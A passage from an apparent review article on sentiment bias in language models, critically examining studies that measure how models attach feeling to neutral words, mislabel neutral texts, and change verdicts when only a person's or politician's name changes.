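Neg_Diff is the model's accuracy on the negative reviews before the word is added, minus its accuracy afterwards. Pos_Diff is the same difference for the positive reviews. The paper doesn't define n, which is presumably the number of values of K.

Suppose that adding a word five times lowers accuracy on negative reviews from 0.90 to 0.80 and raises accuracy on positive reviews from 0.90 to 0.92. Then Neg_Diff is 0.10, Pos_Diff is −0.02, and the term for K = 5 is 0.12/25 = 0.0048. The positive sign means that the word makes the model more likely to classify reviews as positive. The same changes at K = 15 would add only 0.12/225, or about 0.0005, because a word that needs many repetitions to change a prediction has a weaker bias.

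The published scores are on a different scale from the formula's. In RoBERTa-base, "deadly" scores −36.74 and "shone" scores 15.52, but no term for K = 5 can exceed 0.08 when accuracy is expressed as a fraction. The scores can still be used to rank words within the experiment. Researchers could also use the formula to evaluate a method for reducing bias by calculating q before and after applying it.

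### How many neutral words were biased?

Garg and colleagues ran both tests on the 400 words their lexicon lists as neutral. The table gives the percentage of these words with a bias in each model, at the loosest threshold (m = 0.5) for the Association Test and K = 5 for the Shift Test.

| Model | Association Test: positive | Association Test: negative | Shift Test: positive | Shift Test: negative |
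|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 0.75 | 17.0 | 57.0 | 31.0 |
| RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned | 1.75 | 36.2 | 44.5 | 17.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.25 | 12.5 | 63.2 | 23.2 |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 1.25 | 29.5 | 44.5 | 44.8 |

The paper's main figure, 39.25% of neutral words, is close to the Association Test's total for the fine-tuned base model. The Shift Test gives higher totals, between 62% and 89%. The paper mentions no minimum size for a shift, and adding almost any text to 4,000 reviews will change how a model classifies a few of them.

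The tests also give different results for the direction of the bias. In the Association Test, nearly all the biased words are negative. Garg and colleagues report 96% more negative words than positive ones, but the percentages in the table show about 24 times as many, and 96% is the negative words' share of the total. In the Shift Test, positive words outnumber negative ones for every model except the fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, where the numbers are almost equal.

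The method may partly explain why most words come out negative in the Association Test. The probabilities of all the words that could fill the blank must add up to 1. In the fine-tuned base model, a positive word was on average 0.0011 more probable than a negative word after a positive review, a total advantage of 0.44 over 400 words of each kind. After a negative review, the total advantage of negative words was only 0.32. If positive words take up more of the probability after positive reviews than negative words do after negative ones, less is left after positive reviews for words like "cheese" and "carrots". These words would then appear negative even if the model attached no sentiment to them.

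Garg and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can strengthen existing bias. They report that the number of biased words in the Association Test rose by 124.6% for RoBERTa-base and 268% for RoBERTa-large. These figures average the separate percentage increases for positive and negative words, and the 400% increase in positive words for RoBERTa-large was from one word to five. The total number of biased words still rose sharply, by about 114% for the base model and 141% for the large one, but the Shift Test showed no similar increase. With K = 5, the share of biased words fell from 88% to 62% in RoBERTa-base after fine-tuning and rose only from 86% to 89% in RoBERTa-large. In the base model, the score for "deadly" also moved closer to zero, from −36.74 to −24.48, while the score for "shone" rose from 15.52 to 20.62.

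### How far can the two tests be trusted?

Garg and colleagues cite the overlap between the tests as evidence that they measure something real. Across all models, the tests share 70% of the negative words and 100% of the positive ones. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the Association Test found only 12 different positive words and the Shift Test labelled around half of the whole list positive in each model.

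In the fine-tuned base model, the Association Test also labelled negative 76% of the 50 words with the strongest negative scores in the Shift Test, and 56% of the 50 with the weakest. Both figures are above the 36% expected by chance, which is the share of the whole neutral list that the Association Test labelled negative. Agreement between the two tests was higher for the words with stronger scores.

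Even so, agreement between two tests that use the same model, reviews and prompt is weak proof, because both could be responding to the way reviewers complete "It was". The tests also contradict each other on some words. In the fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, "familiar" is among the most negative words in the Association Test but the most positive word in the Shift Test at K = 5. Both results can make sense, because "it was familiar" is a mild complaint about a film, while the word by itself is fairly pleasant.

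The Shift Test also uses reviews that end with the same word repeated five, ten or fifteen times. This is unlike most of the text RoBERTa saw in training, so part of the effect may come from the repetition. Subtracting Pos_Diff from Neg_Diff cancels any loss of accuracy that is the same for both groups of reviews, but not a general shift towards one answer. If repeating any word made RoBERTa somewhat more likely to answer "great", most neutral words would appear positive, as they do in the table for the models without fine-tuning. It would be fairer to measure each word's score against the average shift that many different words cause.

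Separately, some words that the lexicon labels neutral, such as "deadly", may not be. "Screaming" and "plight" are also among the four words with the strongest negative scores in RoBERTa-base. Other words have a second meaning that suits a bad review, such as "vanilla" for something bland and "turkey" for a flop. The 39.25% therefore includes both questionable associations, such as the one with "carrots", and ordinary knowledge of English.

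### Comparing a model's associations with people's

Researchers can compare the sentiment a model attaches to words with people's ratings of those words, instead of using a list of neutral words. Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026) did this in *RPAM* with 399 words that people had rated for pleasantness.

Their method gives a model the phrase "These words are associated:", then the word under study and "and". It takes the model's scores z for a fixed set C of pleasant and unpleasant continuations, such as "sunrise" and "poison", and turns them into probabilities that add up to 1 within the set:

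p(v, t) = exp(z(v, t)) / Σ_{u∈C} exp(z(u, t)),

where t is the word under study and v is one continuation. The word's pleasantness is the average p of the pleasant continuations minus the average p of the unpleasant ones. Because the calculation ignores all other words in the vocabulary, it avoids one difficulty of the Association Test: a change in the total probability of words outside the set can't make a word look more negative.

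The rank correlations between the results and the human ratings were 0.67 for GPT-2, 0.71 for Mistral-7B and 0.70 for the chat version of Mistral-7B. Hodel and colleagues had chosen the prompt's wording by testing candidates on GPT-2 against human ratings, so the Mistral results are more independent evidence.

They also asked the chat model to rate the words on a five-point scale. Its ratings correlated at 0.73 with the pleasantness calculated from its probabilities, and at 0.89 with the human ratings. The old human ratings therefore predicted the model's answers better than this measurement of the model did.

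A high correlation with human ratings shows that the model has learned the words' prior polarity, which it needs to understand English, so it doesn't measure bias. The words that matter for bias are those the model rates differently from people, or those whose association affects a judgement that should rest on something else.

Some models seem to exaggerate the sentiment people attach to words. *The truth is no diaper* (2025) compares people's free associations to emotional words with those of several language models, scoring each response from 0 (extremely negative) to 1 (extremely positive). Llama and Claude gave more positive responses than people to positive words and more negative responses to negative words. The other models also appeared to respond more negatively than people to negative words. The comparison covers words with a clear sentiment, so it doesn't show whether the models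 also exaggerate the mildly positive sentiment of a word like "music".

### Choosing between two words

The methods of Garg et al. and Hodel et al. require a model's word probabilities, which some companies don't provide. Researchers can instead ask a chat model to choose between words. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, used a task that Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues had adapted from a psychological test. The model receives a shuffled list of pleasant and unpleasant words and must write one of two given words next to each.

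Apsel and Jones tested models from 2024 and 2025: OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. In one experiment, they used eight everyday verbs that people rate as neutral. Four of them, "provide", "gain", "guarantee" and "restore", usually appear with good things. The other four, "cause", "commit", "peddle" and "ease", usually appear with bad things, according to earlier research.

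Suppose the model chooses between "restore" and "cause". If it writes "restore" next to five of the six pleasant words and "cause" next to four of the six unpleasant ones, its score is 5/6 + 4/6 − 1 = 0.5. A score of 1 means every choice followed the expected pattern, 0 means no preference, and −1 means every choice went against the pattern.

When Apsel and Jones asked the models directly how pleasant the verbs were, the ratings of the two groups did not differ significantly. In the choice task, however, the average score over all models was clearly above zero. This fits the account of learning from neighbouring words. The direct ratings are weaker evidence because, with four verbs in each group, only a large difference could have reached significance. The difference in Claude's ratings came close (p = 0.069).

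The task also has no option for "neither". A model that writes "cause" next to "nightmares" and "restore" next to "joy" has made a sensible choice that a person would probably make too. The score shows that an association exists, but not whether "cause" would make the model misread a neutral sentence.

### Does reasoning remove the association?

Many recent models can write out intermediate steps before they answer. Apsel and Jones expected this to weaken associations, much as people express less prejudice when they think about their answers. The steps made no significant difference for the eight verbs in any model. For social groups, the effect depended on the model and the words. The table shows scores for some of the pairs they tested with pleasant and unpleasant words. A positive score means that the first member of the pair received more of the pleasant words.

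| Pair | GPT-4.1 (no reasoning) | o3 (reasoning) | Claude, no reasoning | Claude, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White / Black | 0.998 | 0.234 | 0.998 | 0.658 |
| light / dark | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Christian / Muslim terms | 0.825 | −0.081 | 0.513 | −0.011 |
| abled / disabled | 0.997 | 0.348 | 0.937 | 0.528 |
| young / old | 0.467 | 0.752 | 0.904 | 0.887 |

With reasoning, the preference for "White" over "Black" fell sharply, but the preference for "light" over "dark" stayed near its maximum. The researchers suggest that the models were less likely to treat the second choice as racial because "light" and "dark" have common meanings unrelated to skin. They think reasoning may lead models to apply the values that companies train into them, which cover racial stereotypes but not the ordinary sentiment of words like "dark" or "cause". If so, reasoning would do little to reduce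 sentiment bias in common words. The OpenAI figures are weaker evidence than Claude's because GPT-4.1 and o3 are different models and may differ in more than reasoning.

Gemini and Llama showed almost no overall change with the instruction to reason. Llama's average score was 0.462 without the instruction and 0.461 with it. However, the Llama result is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning, because the prompt with the instruction to think step by step also prohibited any text beyond the word pairs, leaving no room to write out the steps.

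Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, also found that reasoning did not significantly reduce associations. They tested ten models on social categories such as race and socioeconomic status. Stronger associations predicted more discriminatory choices in medical decision tasks. This is better evidence of a practical effect than the hate speech results for static vectors, but it concerns social groups, so it doesn't show that the sentiment a model attaches to "cheese" or "December" affects its decisions.

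## When a classifier reads feeling into a neutral sentence, is it wrong?

A model can associate "Monday" with something unpleasant and still give a neutral label to a tweet that only mentions the day. In *To Labor is Not to Suffer*, Chen, Karimi and colleagues (2025) gave five chat models about 20,000 short texts that human annotators had labelled neutral, to see how often the models would get them wrong. The models labelled most of the texts positive or negative.

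### Error rates on neutral texts

The texts were 7,323 tweets from SemEval-2017, a research competition that included Twitter sentiment, and 12,748 Reddit comments from the GoEmotions collection. The SemEval annotators labeled each tweet positive, negative or neutral. The GoEmotions annotators looked for particular emotions, such as joy, sadness and anger, and used "neutral" for comments without any.

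Chen and colleagues gave the models no labelled examples. They wrote two prompts and put the three labels in three different orders, making six versions. They asked the models which sentiment a text expressed but didn't explain what counts as neutral.

Chen and colleagues call their measure the false negative rate, a confusing name here. It is the percentage of neutral texts that a model fails to recognise as neutral, so a neutral tweet labelled positive counts as a "false negative". The table shows this percentage and its breakdown by wrong label.

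| Model | SemEval: called positive | SemEval: called negative | SemEval: total | GoEmotions: called positive | GoEmotions: called negative | GoEmotions: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on SemEval | 14.3 | 13.0 | 27.3 | 14.0 | 43.2 | 57.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 29.1 | 33.3 | 62.5 | 17.1 | 54.5 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.2 | 26.5 | 75.7 | 26.1 | 52.0 | 78.1 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 39.6 | 39.1 | 78.7 | 10.6 | 80.6 | 91.3 |
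| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 63.5 | 21.9 | 85.4 | 32.8 | 42.7 | 75.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.7 | 35.5 | 90.2 | 25.8 | 60.4 | 86.2 |

Even the best chat model made more than twice as many errors on SemEval as RoBERTa did. Prompt wording doesn't explain the gap, since the standard deviation across prompts was only 4 to 6 points.

But fine-tuning on SemEval gave RoBERTa an advantage over the chat models, because it had learned where that competition's annotators draw the line between neutral and mildly positive. On GoEmotions, RoBERTa's error rate doubled to 57.2%, while a BERT model fine-tuned on that dataset had an error rate of only 21%. Chen and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning hides a bias acquired in pre-training, and that the bias returns when the text is unfamiliar. The errors could also arise because RoBERTa applied the SemEval convention to comments labelled under a different one. For example,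 "This shop closes too early" is a complaint, but an annotator looking for joy or anger might well label it neutral.

One of the error rates is also hard to reconcile with another result in the same paper. The main experiment gives a rate of 75.7% for Llama 3.1, but in a smaller test on SemEval tweets, a Llama 3 model had an F1 score of 0.59 for the neutral class. F1 combines precision (the share of texts labelled neutral that are neutral) with recall (the share of neutral texts that are labelled neutral). A score of 0.59 requires recall of at least 42%, so the error rate in that test was at most 58%. A different version or prompt might explain the gap, but the exact rates depend on the set-up.

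Chen and colleagues also write that all five chat models leaned positive on SemEval and negative on GoEmotions. Their figures support the claim about GoEmotions, but on SemEval only Llama, Gemma and GPT-3.5 Turbo clearly lean positive. DeepSeek's errors are split almost evenly between positive and negative, and GPT-4 Turbo leans slightly negative.

They suggest that the direction changes because the two collections use different words. GoEmotions has more words about money and feelings, and fewer about leisure and the future. Negative-emotion words, for example, make up 3.0% of the average GoEmotions text and 1.4% of the average SemEval text. Another possible explanation for that difference is that some of the Reddit comments labelled neutral are negative.

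### Words about work, money and death

To connect the errors to particular words, Chen and colleagues used LIWC2015, a dictionary program that sorts words into categories such as work, family and death. They gave each text a score for each of 24 categories,

s_d = 100 × C_d / N,

where C_d is the number of words from category d and N is the total number of words. A ten-word tweet with one word about work scores 10 for work. They then grouped neutral texts with similar scores, calculated the error rate in each group, and measured the correlation between score and error rate. They did this separately for errors towards positive and errors towards negative.

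Many of the correlations were strong. DeepSeek's errors towards negative correlated at 0.77 with work words, and Gemma's errors towards positive correlated at 0.74 with leisure words. But the results often differed between the two collections. For work words, the strongest correlation in any model, in either direction, was 0.77 on GoEmotions and only 0.34 on SemEval. For money words it was 0.76 and 0.50, and for death words 0.59 and 0.71. With more religious words, Gemma made fewer errors towards negative on GoEmotions but more on SemEval.

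The method also makes the correlations look stronger than they are for individual texts. Chen and colleagues gave every text the error rate of its whole group, which removes most of the variation between texts. They left out texts with no words from the category, so the correlation for work doesn't compare tweets that mention work with tweets that don't.

Text length is another problem, because one word from the work category gives a score of 20 in a five-word text but 4 in a 25-word text. High scores therefore come mostly from short texts, and if a model tends to label short comments negative, its negative errors will correlate with almost every category.

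On GoEmotions, DeepSeek's errors towards negative rose with the share of work words, but also with the share of words about friends (correlation 0.62) and rewards (0.79). The model is unlikely to have a negative association with friends and rewards. GPT-4 Turbo's errors towards negative fell as words about friends or rewards became more common (correlation −0.82 for both), which is what positive associations would produce.

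Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their correlations don't establish a cause. They also give two examples of GPT-3.5 explaining its labels. It labelled "I'm surprised that it will be Monday tomorrow" negative, on the grounds that the writer wasn't looking forward to the new week, and a headline about "Courageous Americans Overcoming Media Pressure To Be Thin" positive, on the grounds that courage is a good quality. These explanations may not be the real reasons for the labels, but the one about Monday describes an association that the sentence doesn't express.

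### Newer models

The five chat models date from 2023 and 2024. Results for newer ones vary a great deal with the texts and the instructions.

The best scores come from a test in Nepali. Baral, Nepal and Basnet (2026), in *NEPSEE*, had models classify sentences from tweets by politicians and journalists as positive, negative or neutral. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average F1 of 0.896 across the three classes, Gemini 3.8 Flash 0.891 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.882. The paper gives no separate score for neutral, but Claude's must have been at least about 0.69, because F1 on the other two classes cannot exceed 1.

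This is much better than the results of Chen and colleagues, but newer models are only one possible reason. The prompt in the Nepali test repeated the annotators' instructions to judge the sentiment the writer expresses, not the event. The test also left out every sentence on which the two annotators disagreed about polarity. Baral and colleagues point out that this makes the test easier and that it hardly tests the boundary between neutral and positive.

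In *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?*, Karakaş and Şimşek (2026) tested models on Turkish product reviews, including neutral ones, which are harder to classify. Their models were older and smaller than Claude or Gemini. Llama 3.1 8B mislabelled 84% of neutral reviews and called 70% of them positive. Qwen3 32B mislabelled 69%, and a fine-tuned Turkish BERT model 39%. When the researchers removed the neutral reviews, Qwen's overall accuracy rose from 77% to 91%, slightly above the fine-tuned model's.

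We can therefore learn little about this problem from tests without a neutral class. *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification* (2026) covers Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its prompt allowed only the answers "positive" and "negative". Overall scores can also hide the problem. In *Longitudinal Multi-Dimensional Analysis of India-Pakistan Conflict Discourse on Reddit (2019-2025)* (2026), GPT-5.2's sentiment labels agreed with human labels at 0.72, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but this figure combines all the labels.

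The closest result for a recent OpenAI model concerns stance, or whether a writer is for or against something. *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had an F1 of only 0.59 for the neutral class on one of two datasets. This score doesn't measure sentiment bias, because a writer can be neutral about a proposal while sounding cheerful or angry.

Asking a more precise question seems to help. In *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), researchers asked gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to identify a Reddit poster's attitude towards a particular AI system mentioned in the post. It mislabelled 26% of 82 neutral posts. *Approaches to Analysing Historical Newspapers Using LLMs* (2026), which also covers sentiment towards particular things, reports the same error rate for neutral texts, and neutral was the class the model recognised best. However,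 neither study compared these results with those from a vaguer question on the same texts.

Models can also make the opposite error and label text neutral when people read feeling in it. *Large Language Models' Varying Accuracy in Recognizing Risk-Promoting and Health-Supporting Sentiments* (2025) tested versions of Llama, GPT and Gemini on posts about topics including HPV vaccination. Neutral posts were the hardest for all three, but most errors were neutral labels on posts that people had read as for or against a health measure. In *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026), a RoBERTa classifier labelled 89 app reviews neutral, while human coders chose that label for only 41. A classifier that overuses the neutral label would do well on a test containing only neutral texts, and one that labelled everything neutral would get a perfect score. An error rate like that of Chen and colleagues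 is therefore meaningful only alongside results on positive and negative texts.

### Would another person agree that the text is neutral?

All these error rates are accurate only if the human labels are right. Readers can check the labels in the Nepali data, because Baral and colleagues published how often their two annotators disagreed.

Both annotators read the same sentences with the same instructions. Of the 4,943 sentences that both could label, annotator A called 29.5% neutral and annotator B called 45.0% neutral. They chose opposite polarities for only 2.4% of the sentences, but of the sentences that A called positive, B called 47% neutral.

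We can use these figures to score a person the way Chen and colleagues score a model. B labelled about 2,220 sentences neutral, and A saw a feeling in about 1,180 of them. A's error rate on neutral texts would therefore be about 53% if we treated B's labels as correct, and B's would be about 28% if we treated A's as correct.

GPT-4 Turbo's 62.5% on SemEval looks less alarming next to a careful human reader's 53%, although the texts and languages differ and only two people were sampled. Gemma's 90% is still far above both. The comparison also helps explain why fine-tuned models do well, because they can learn the habits of the annotators whose labels they must reproduce.

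Karakaş and Şimşek list factual statements, mixed feelings, weak feelings and borderline cases as kinds of neutral text. One neutral review in their data advises buyers to order a larger size because the item is tight, and calls the quality average. A model that labels this review positive has made a mistake, but it may just be bad at recognising lukewarm opinions. The sentiment it attaches to any one word is probably not the cause.

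### Facts that imply a feeling

Some sentences express a clear opinion without an opinion term. One is "15% gratuity automatically added to the bill", which Wang and colleagues list among their bias-reducing model's errors. The model classified the sentiment towards "bill" as neutral, whereas annotators had labelled it negative. The diner only reports a fact, but few people would mention an automatic charge in a review if they were happy about it.

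A sentence can convey feeling without using opinion words. Researchers call this implicit sentiment, and some call such sentences polar facts. Li, Zou and colleagues (2021) give the example of a waiter who "poured water on my hand and walked away" in *Learning Implicit Sentiment in Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis with Supervised Contrastive Pre-Training*. They found no opinion words about the aspect term in 27% of the examples in a standard set of restaurant reviews and 30% of those in a set of laptop reviews.

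Those percentages probably overstate how common implicit sentiment is. Li, Zou and colleagues sorted examples only by whether they contained opinion words, so a mention that expresses no feeling would also count as "implicit". Their restaurant test set has about 267 "implicit" examples. Wang and colleagues, working with nearly the same data, counted 137 neutral aspect terms without an opinion term. If these are the same examples, about half of the "implicit" group is neutral.

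A BERT model correctly classified 92.7% of the restaurant examples with opinion words, but only 63.7% of those without. The second figure doesn't show whether the errors came from missing a feeling that a reader would infer or from detecting one that wasn't there.

Li, Zou and colleagues raised the 63.7% to 72.3% by training the model further on 1.56 million sentences from restaurant reviews. They labelled each sentence positive if its review had five stars and negative if it had one. This training teaches a model which facts tend to appear in good and bad reviews. It also seemed to improve the model's use of context. On test sentences altered to contain misleading opinions about other things, its accuracy fell by 9 points, compared with 28 for an ordinary BERT model.

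These results are a serious reason not to treat every positive or negative label on a "neutral" text as bias. People understand what a writer means partly by knowing which things are usually welcome and which are not. To classify "There was mould on the bread" as a complaint, a classifier has to use the negative prior polarity of "mould".

Prior polarity doesn't solve every case. "Bill" isn't a strongly negative word and "gratuity" is, if anything, pleasant, so the charge in the restaurant review is annoying only to someone who knows how tipping usually works. Li, Zou and colleagues pair their waiter with a bartender who "continued to pour champagne from his reserve", so "pour" appears once in a complaint and once in a compliment. In another pair, ten hours of battery life is good and one hour is bad. The evidence in these examples comes from the whole situation, so a fixed score for each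 word would be little help.

Researchers have also designed prompts to detect implied opinions. *Application of Multiple Chain-of-Thought in Contrastive Reasoning for Implicit Sentiment Analysis* (2025) describes an earlier method called THOR, which has a model identify the aspect being discussed, infer the writer's implied opinion of it, and then choose a polarity. This could help with the gratuity example, but it could also lead a model to find an opinion in "There's candlelight and music", since the second step assumes that there is one. The paper's newer method has the model generate arguments for positive, negative and neutral in turn, then compare them, so it at least considers reasons for a neutral reading.

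### Adding word polarity on purpose

If prior polarity is useful evidence, teaching a model more of it should improve its accuracy. Two projects tried this with RoBERTa.

Tian, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *SKEP*, began with 46 common words from an existing list of positive and negative words, such as "great" and "disappointed". They then worked out the polarity of other words from the company they keep in Amazon reviews:

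WP(w) = Σ PMI(w, positive seed) − Σ PMI(w, negative seed).

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two words appear together than they would by chance. If a word's polarity score, WP(w), is above zero, the method treats the word as positive. During further pre-training, RoBERTa had to recover hidden sentiment words, predict their polarity, and recover pairs such as a product feature and the word that describes it.

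This raised accuracy from 78.1% to 81.3% on laptop reviews and from 84.9% to 87.9% on restaurant reviews. But when Tian and colleagues added the tasks one at a time, predicting polarity increased accuracy by only 0.2 points on laptops and 0.3 on restaurants. Hiding sentiment words and recovering pairs helped more, as did the extra review text. Fixed polarities can also be crude. The starting list includes "long" as a negative word, while *Developing a Comprehensive Framework for Sentiment Analysis in Turkish* (2025) uses "This ultrabook has a long battery life" as an example of implied praise.

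*SentiLARE* (Ke, Ji and colleagues, 2019) takes polarity from SentiWordNet. It scores each word in a sentence by averaging the scores of the word's senses, with more weight on common senses and on those whose dictionary definitions resemble the sentence. RoBERTa receives the result as an extra input and learns to predict it for hidden words. It also trains on 6.7 million reviews with star ratings.

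Ke and colleagues tested versions of the model with different polarity information. The table shows the percentage of film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which uses five labels, and of aspect terms in restaurant reviews that each version labelled correctly.

| Model | Film reviews | Restaurant reviews |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 54.89 | 86.07 |
| SentiLARE without word polarity | 57.95 | 87.64 |
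| SentiLARE with a fixed polarity for each word | 56.86 | 88.05 |
| SentiLARE with polarity that depends on context | 58.59 | 88.32 |

Most of the improvement over RoBERTa remains without word polarity, so it must come from other parts of the method, such as training on star ratings. Context-dependent polarity adds another 0.6 or 0.7 points. A fixed polarity for each word helps less on restaurant reviews and is worse than no polarity on film reviews.

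These projects support the objection, but only modestly. Word polarity helps a little on average, and it helps more when the model first identifies how the word is used in the sentence. Neither project reports results for neutral examples alone, where a stronger prior would be most likely to hurt performance. But with SentiLARE, the average F1 over the three classes rose from 79.2 to 81.6 on restaurant reviews, so a large loss on neutral examples is unlikely.

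### When is a prior legitimate?

A reasonable rule is that a model may use a word's prior polarity when the text leaves the writer's feeling open and a fair reader would draw the same conclusion from that word. It should not do so when the context suggests a different feeling, or when the word appears in a name and gives no information about how the name's bearer behaved. By this rule, a model is right to call the mouldy bread negative but wrong to read approval into the "Trust" in an organisation's name.

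The rule is harder to apply to the examples in this debate. Chen and colleagues treat "courageous" as a case of bias, but the headline does praise its subjects, at least on the surface. If it is satire, as it seems to be, the model's error was failing to detect the irony from the context, which a weaker association with "courageous" wouldn't necessarily have prevented.

The Monday sentence is harder to judge. Plenty of people dislike Mondays, and someone surprised that one is coming may well be dismayed. But the writer might also be on holiday and have lost track of the days. A fair reader would probably label the sentence neutral, or mildly negative if neutral weren't an option. A negative label for "The meeting is on Monday" would clearly be wrong, because nothing in that sentence suggests how the writer feels.

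Even the candlelight sentence is ambiguous. In a restaurant review, candlelight and music suggest a pleasant evening, and some readers would take the sentence as mild praise. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) presents "The product arrived on time" as a neutral sentence that models may wrongly call positive, but customers who bother to mention punctual delivery are usually satisfied with it. The sentence about the diner who "heard music playing" and discovered a lounge is a better example of bias, because the music only explains how the diner found the room.

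People also differ in what they infer. De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*, found that people became more cautious about unstated meanings in short, factual texts. In texts rich in social detail, the two language models tested were more cautious than people. Adding a feeling is therefore hardest to justify in short factual sentences, where a model also has the least context to correct a word's usual associations.

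Apsel and Jones took their neutral verbs from work by Hauser and Schwarz, who found in indirect tests that people also associate these words with good or bad things. A model that scores "cause" as slightly negative may reflect an association that many people share. Whether that is a fault depends on the task. The association would help predict how readers will react to a press release, but would mislead someone trying to find out what its writer thinks.

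A sentence's polarity can also depend on the reader's interests. *Developing a Comprehensive Framework for Sentiment Analysis in Turkish* discusses a writer who is happy that house prices have fallen, which is good news for buyers and bad news for sellers. Without the word "happy", the same news would have no single correct polarity. The Nepali instruction to judge the writer and not the event handles this fairly well. Under it, a factual report of a death is neutral, even though the event is sad.

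A sensible guess about each text can still distort the total. Suppose 60% of the people who write a sentence like the one about Monday are unhappy. Calling every such sentence negative would be right 60% of the time, but a survey based on those labels would count all of the writers as unhappy. Chen and colleagues worry mainly about this kind of use, in which companies or researchers estimate public mood from thousands of posts. The total would be much more accurate if the classifier instead gave each sentence a 60% probability of being negative.

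The study's correlations can't show how many of the errors are unjustified. If a model labels neutral texts negative more often when they contain more words about death, it might be adding a feeling that isn't there. But some of the writers might be grieving in a way the annotators missed, or the texts might just be short.

Two further steps would separate these explanations. One is a counterfactual test, such as replacing "Monday" with "Thursday" to see whether the model's label changes. The other is to ask new readers, who haven't seen the model's answer, whether the original text expresses or implies a feeling. If the model's label changes and the readers see no feeling, the error is sentiment bias. If the model's label changes but most readers see the same feeling as the model, the model's use of the prior was legitimate and the original "neutral" label is questionable. If the model's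 label stays the same, the cause is elsewhere in the text or in the model's general leaning. Chen and colleagues took neither step, so their error rates are best read as an upper limit on how often these models showed sentiment bias on those texts.

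## Does the verdict change when only the name changes?

Names suit the counterfactual test well because swapping Amanda for Latisha usually doesn't change what a sentence means. Researchers have run this test on ordinary first names, politicians and companies, and nearly every model they tried changed some of its verdicts. The size and cause of the effect are less clear.

### Sentences with a slot for a person

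The template test for sentiment systems goes back to Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*. They wrote eleven short sentence templates with a slot for a person, such as "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking". They filled the slot with 40 first names, half common among African Americans and half among European Americans, and with pairs of phrases such as "my mom" and "my dad". Seven of the templates contain an emotion word. The other four, such as "I saw my mom in the market", express no feeling. The eleven templates produced 8,640 sentences.

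Fifty teams in the SemEval-2018 competition ran their systems on these sentences without knowing what the sentences were for. The systems rated texts from 0 to 1, either for overall sentiment or for the intensity of one emotion, and the teams submitted 219 sets of ratings. Kiritchenko and Mohammad then checked whether each system's ratings for matched sentences differed consistently in one direction.

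Of the 36 submissions that rated overall sentiment, 22 gave more positive ratings to sentences about women and nine to sentences about men, while five showed no significant difference. For first names, 29 gave more positive ratings to sentences with European American names and four to sentences with African American names, while three showed no significant difference. The consistent gaps were small, averaging 0.03 or less, but the largest gap for a single pair of sentences was 0.34.

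A system could pass this test even if its scores change a lot depending on the person mentioned. If it rates "my mom" above "my dad" in one sentence and below in the next, the differences cancel out. In the anger task, the twelve submissions without a significant gender difference had average gaps of about 0.04, more than twice those of the other submissions. Most systems that passed also did poorly on ordinary tweets.

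The gaps tended to be larger in sentences without an emotion word. In the sentiment task, when a system rated the female version higher, the average gap was 0.020 across all sentences and 0.025 across the neutral ones. Garg and colleagues similarly found that longer prompts hid the bias.

### 1,319 politicians in the same sentences

Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, replaced the short templates with 450 real sentences about politicians from European news articles, 150 each labelled positive, neutral and negative. They inserted each of 1,319 politicians' names into every sentence, adapting the wording for men and women, and used versions in English, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Chinese. Seven models, including GPT-4o-mini and two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen, classified the sentiment towards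 the politician, producing nearly 25 million predictions.

Their inconsistency metric measures how much a model's labels vary when only the name changes. For sentence i, let p_l be the share of names for which the model chooses label l. The entropy of the labels is

H_i = −Σ_l p_l log₂ p_l,

and the inconsistency metric is the mean entropy over all m sentences:

IC = (1/m) Σ_i H_i.

If a model gives a sentence the same label for every name, the entropy is zero. If it labels the sentence neutral for seven names out of ten and negative for the other three, the entropy is −0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 = 0.88 bits. The maximum for three labels is 1.58 bits, reached when each label applies to a third of the names.

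The metric doesn't show which names a model favours, and it gives little weight to a strong bias against a few people. A model that wrongly labelled the same 13 politicians negative in every sentence, and labelled everyone else correctly, would score only 0.08. A model that always answered "neutral" would score a perfect zero while mislabelling two thirds of the sentences. Elbouanani and colleagues therefore report accuracy alongside inconsistency, as well as the average sentiment for each politician and political alignment.

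All 42 combinations of model and language gave inconsistent labels. On average, the models gave more positive labels to politicians on the left, centre-left and centre, and more negative labels to those on the right and far right. The pattern was stronger in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese. In Arabic, however, GPT-4o-mini rated far-right politicians significantly higher than politicians on the mainstream right, and the smaller Llama model showed no significant bias against the far right.

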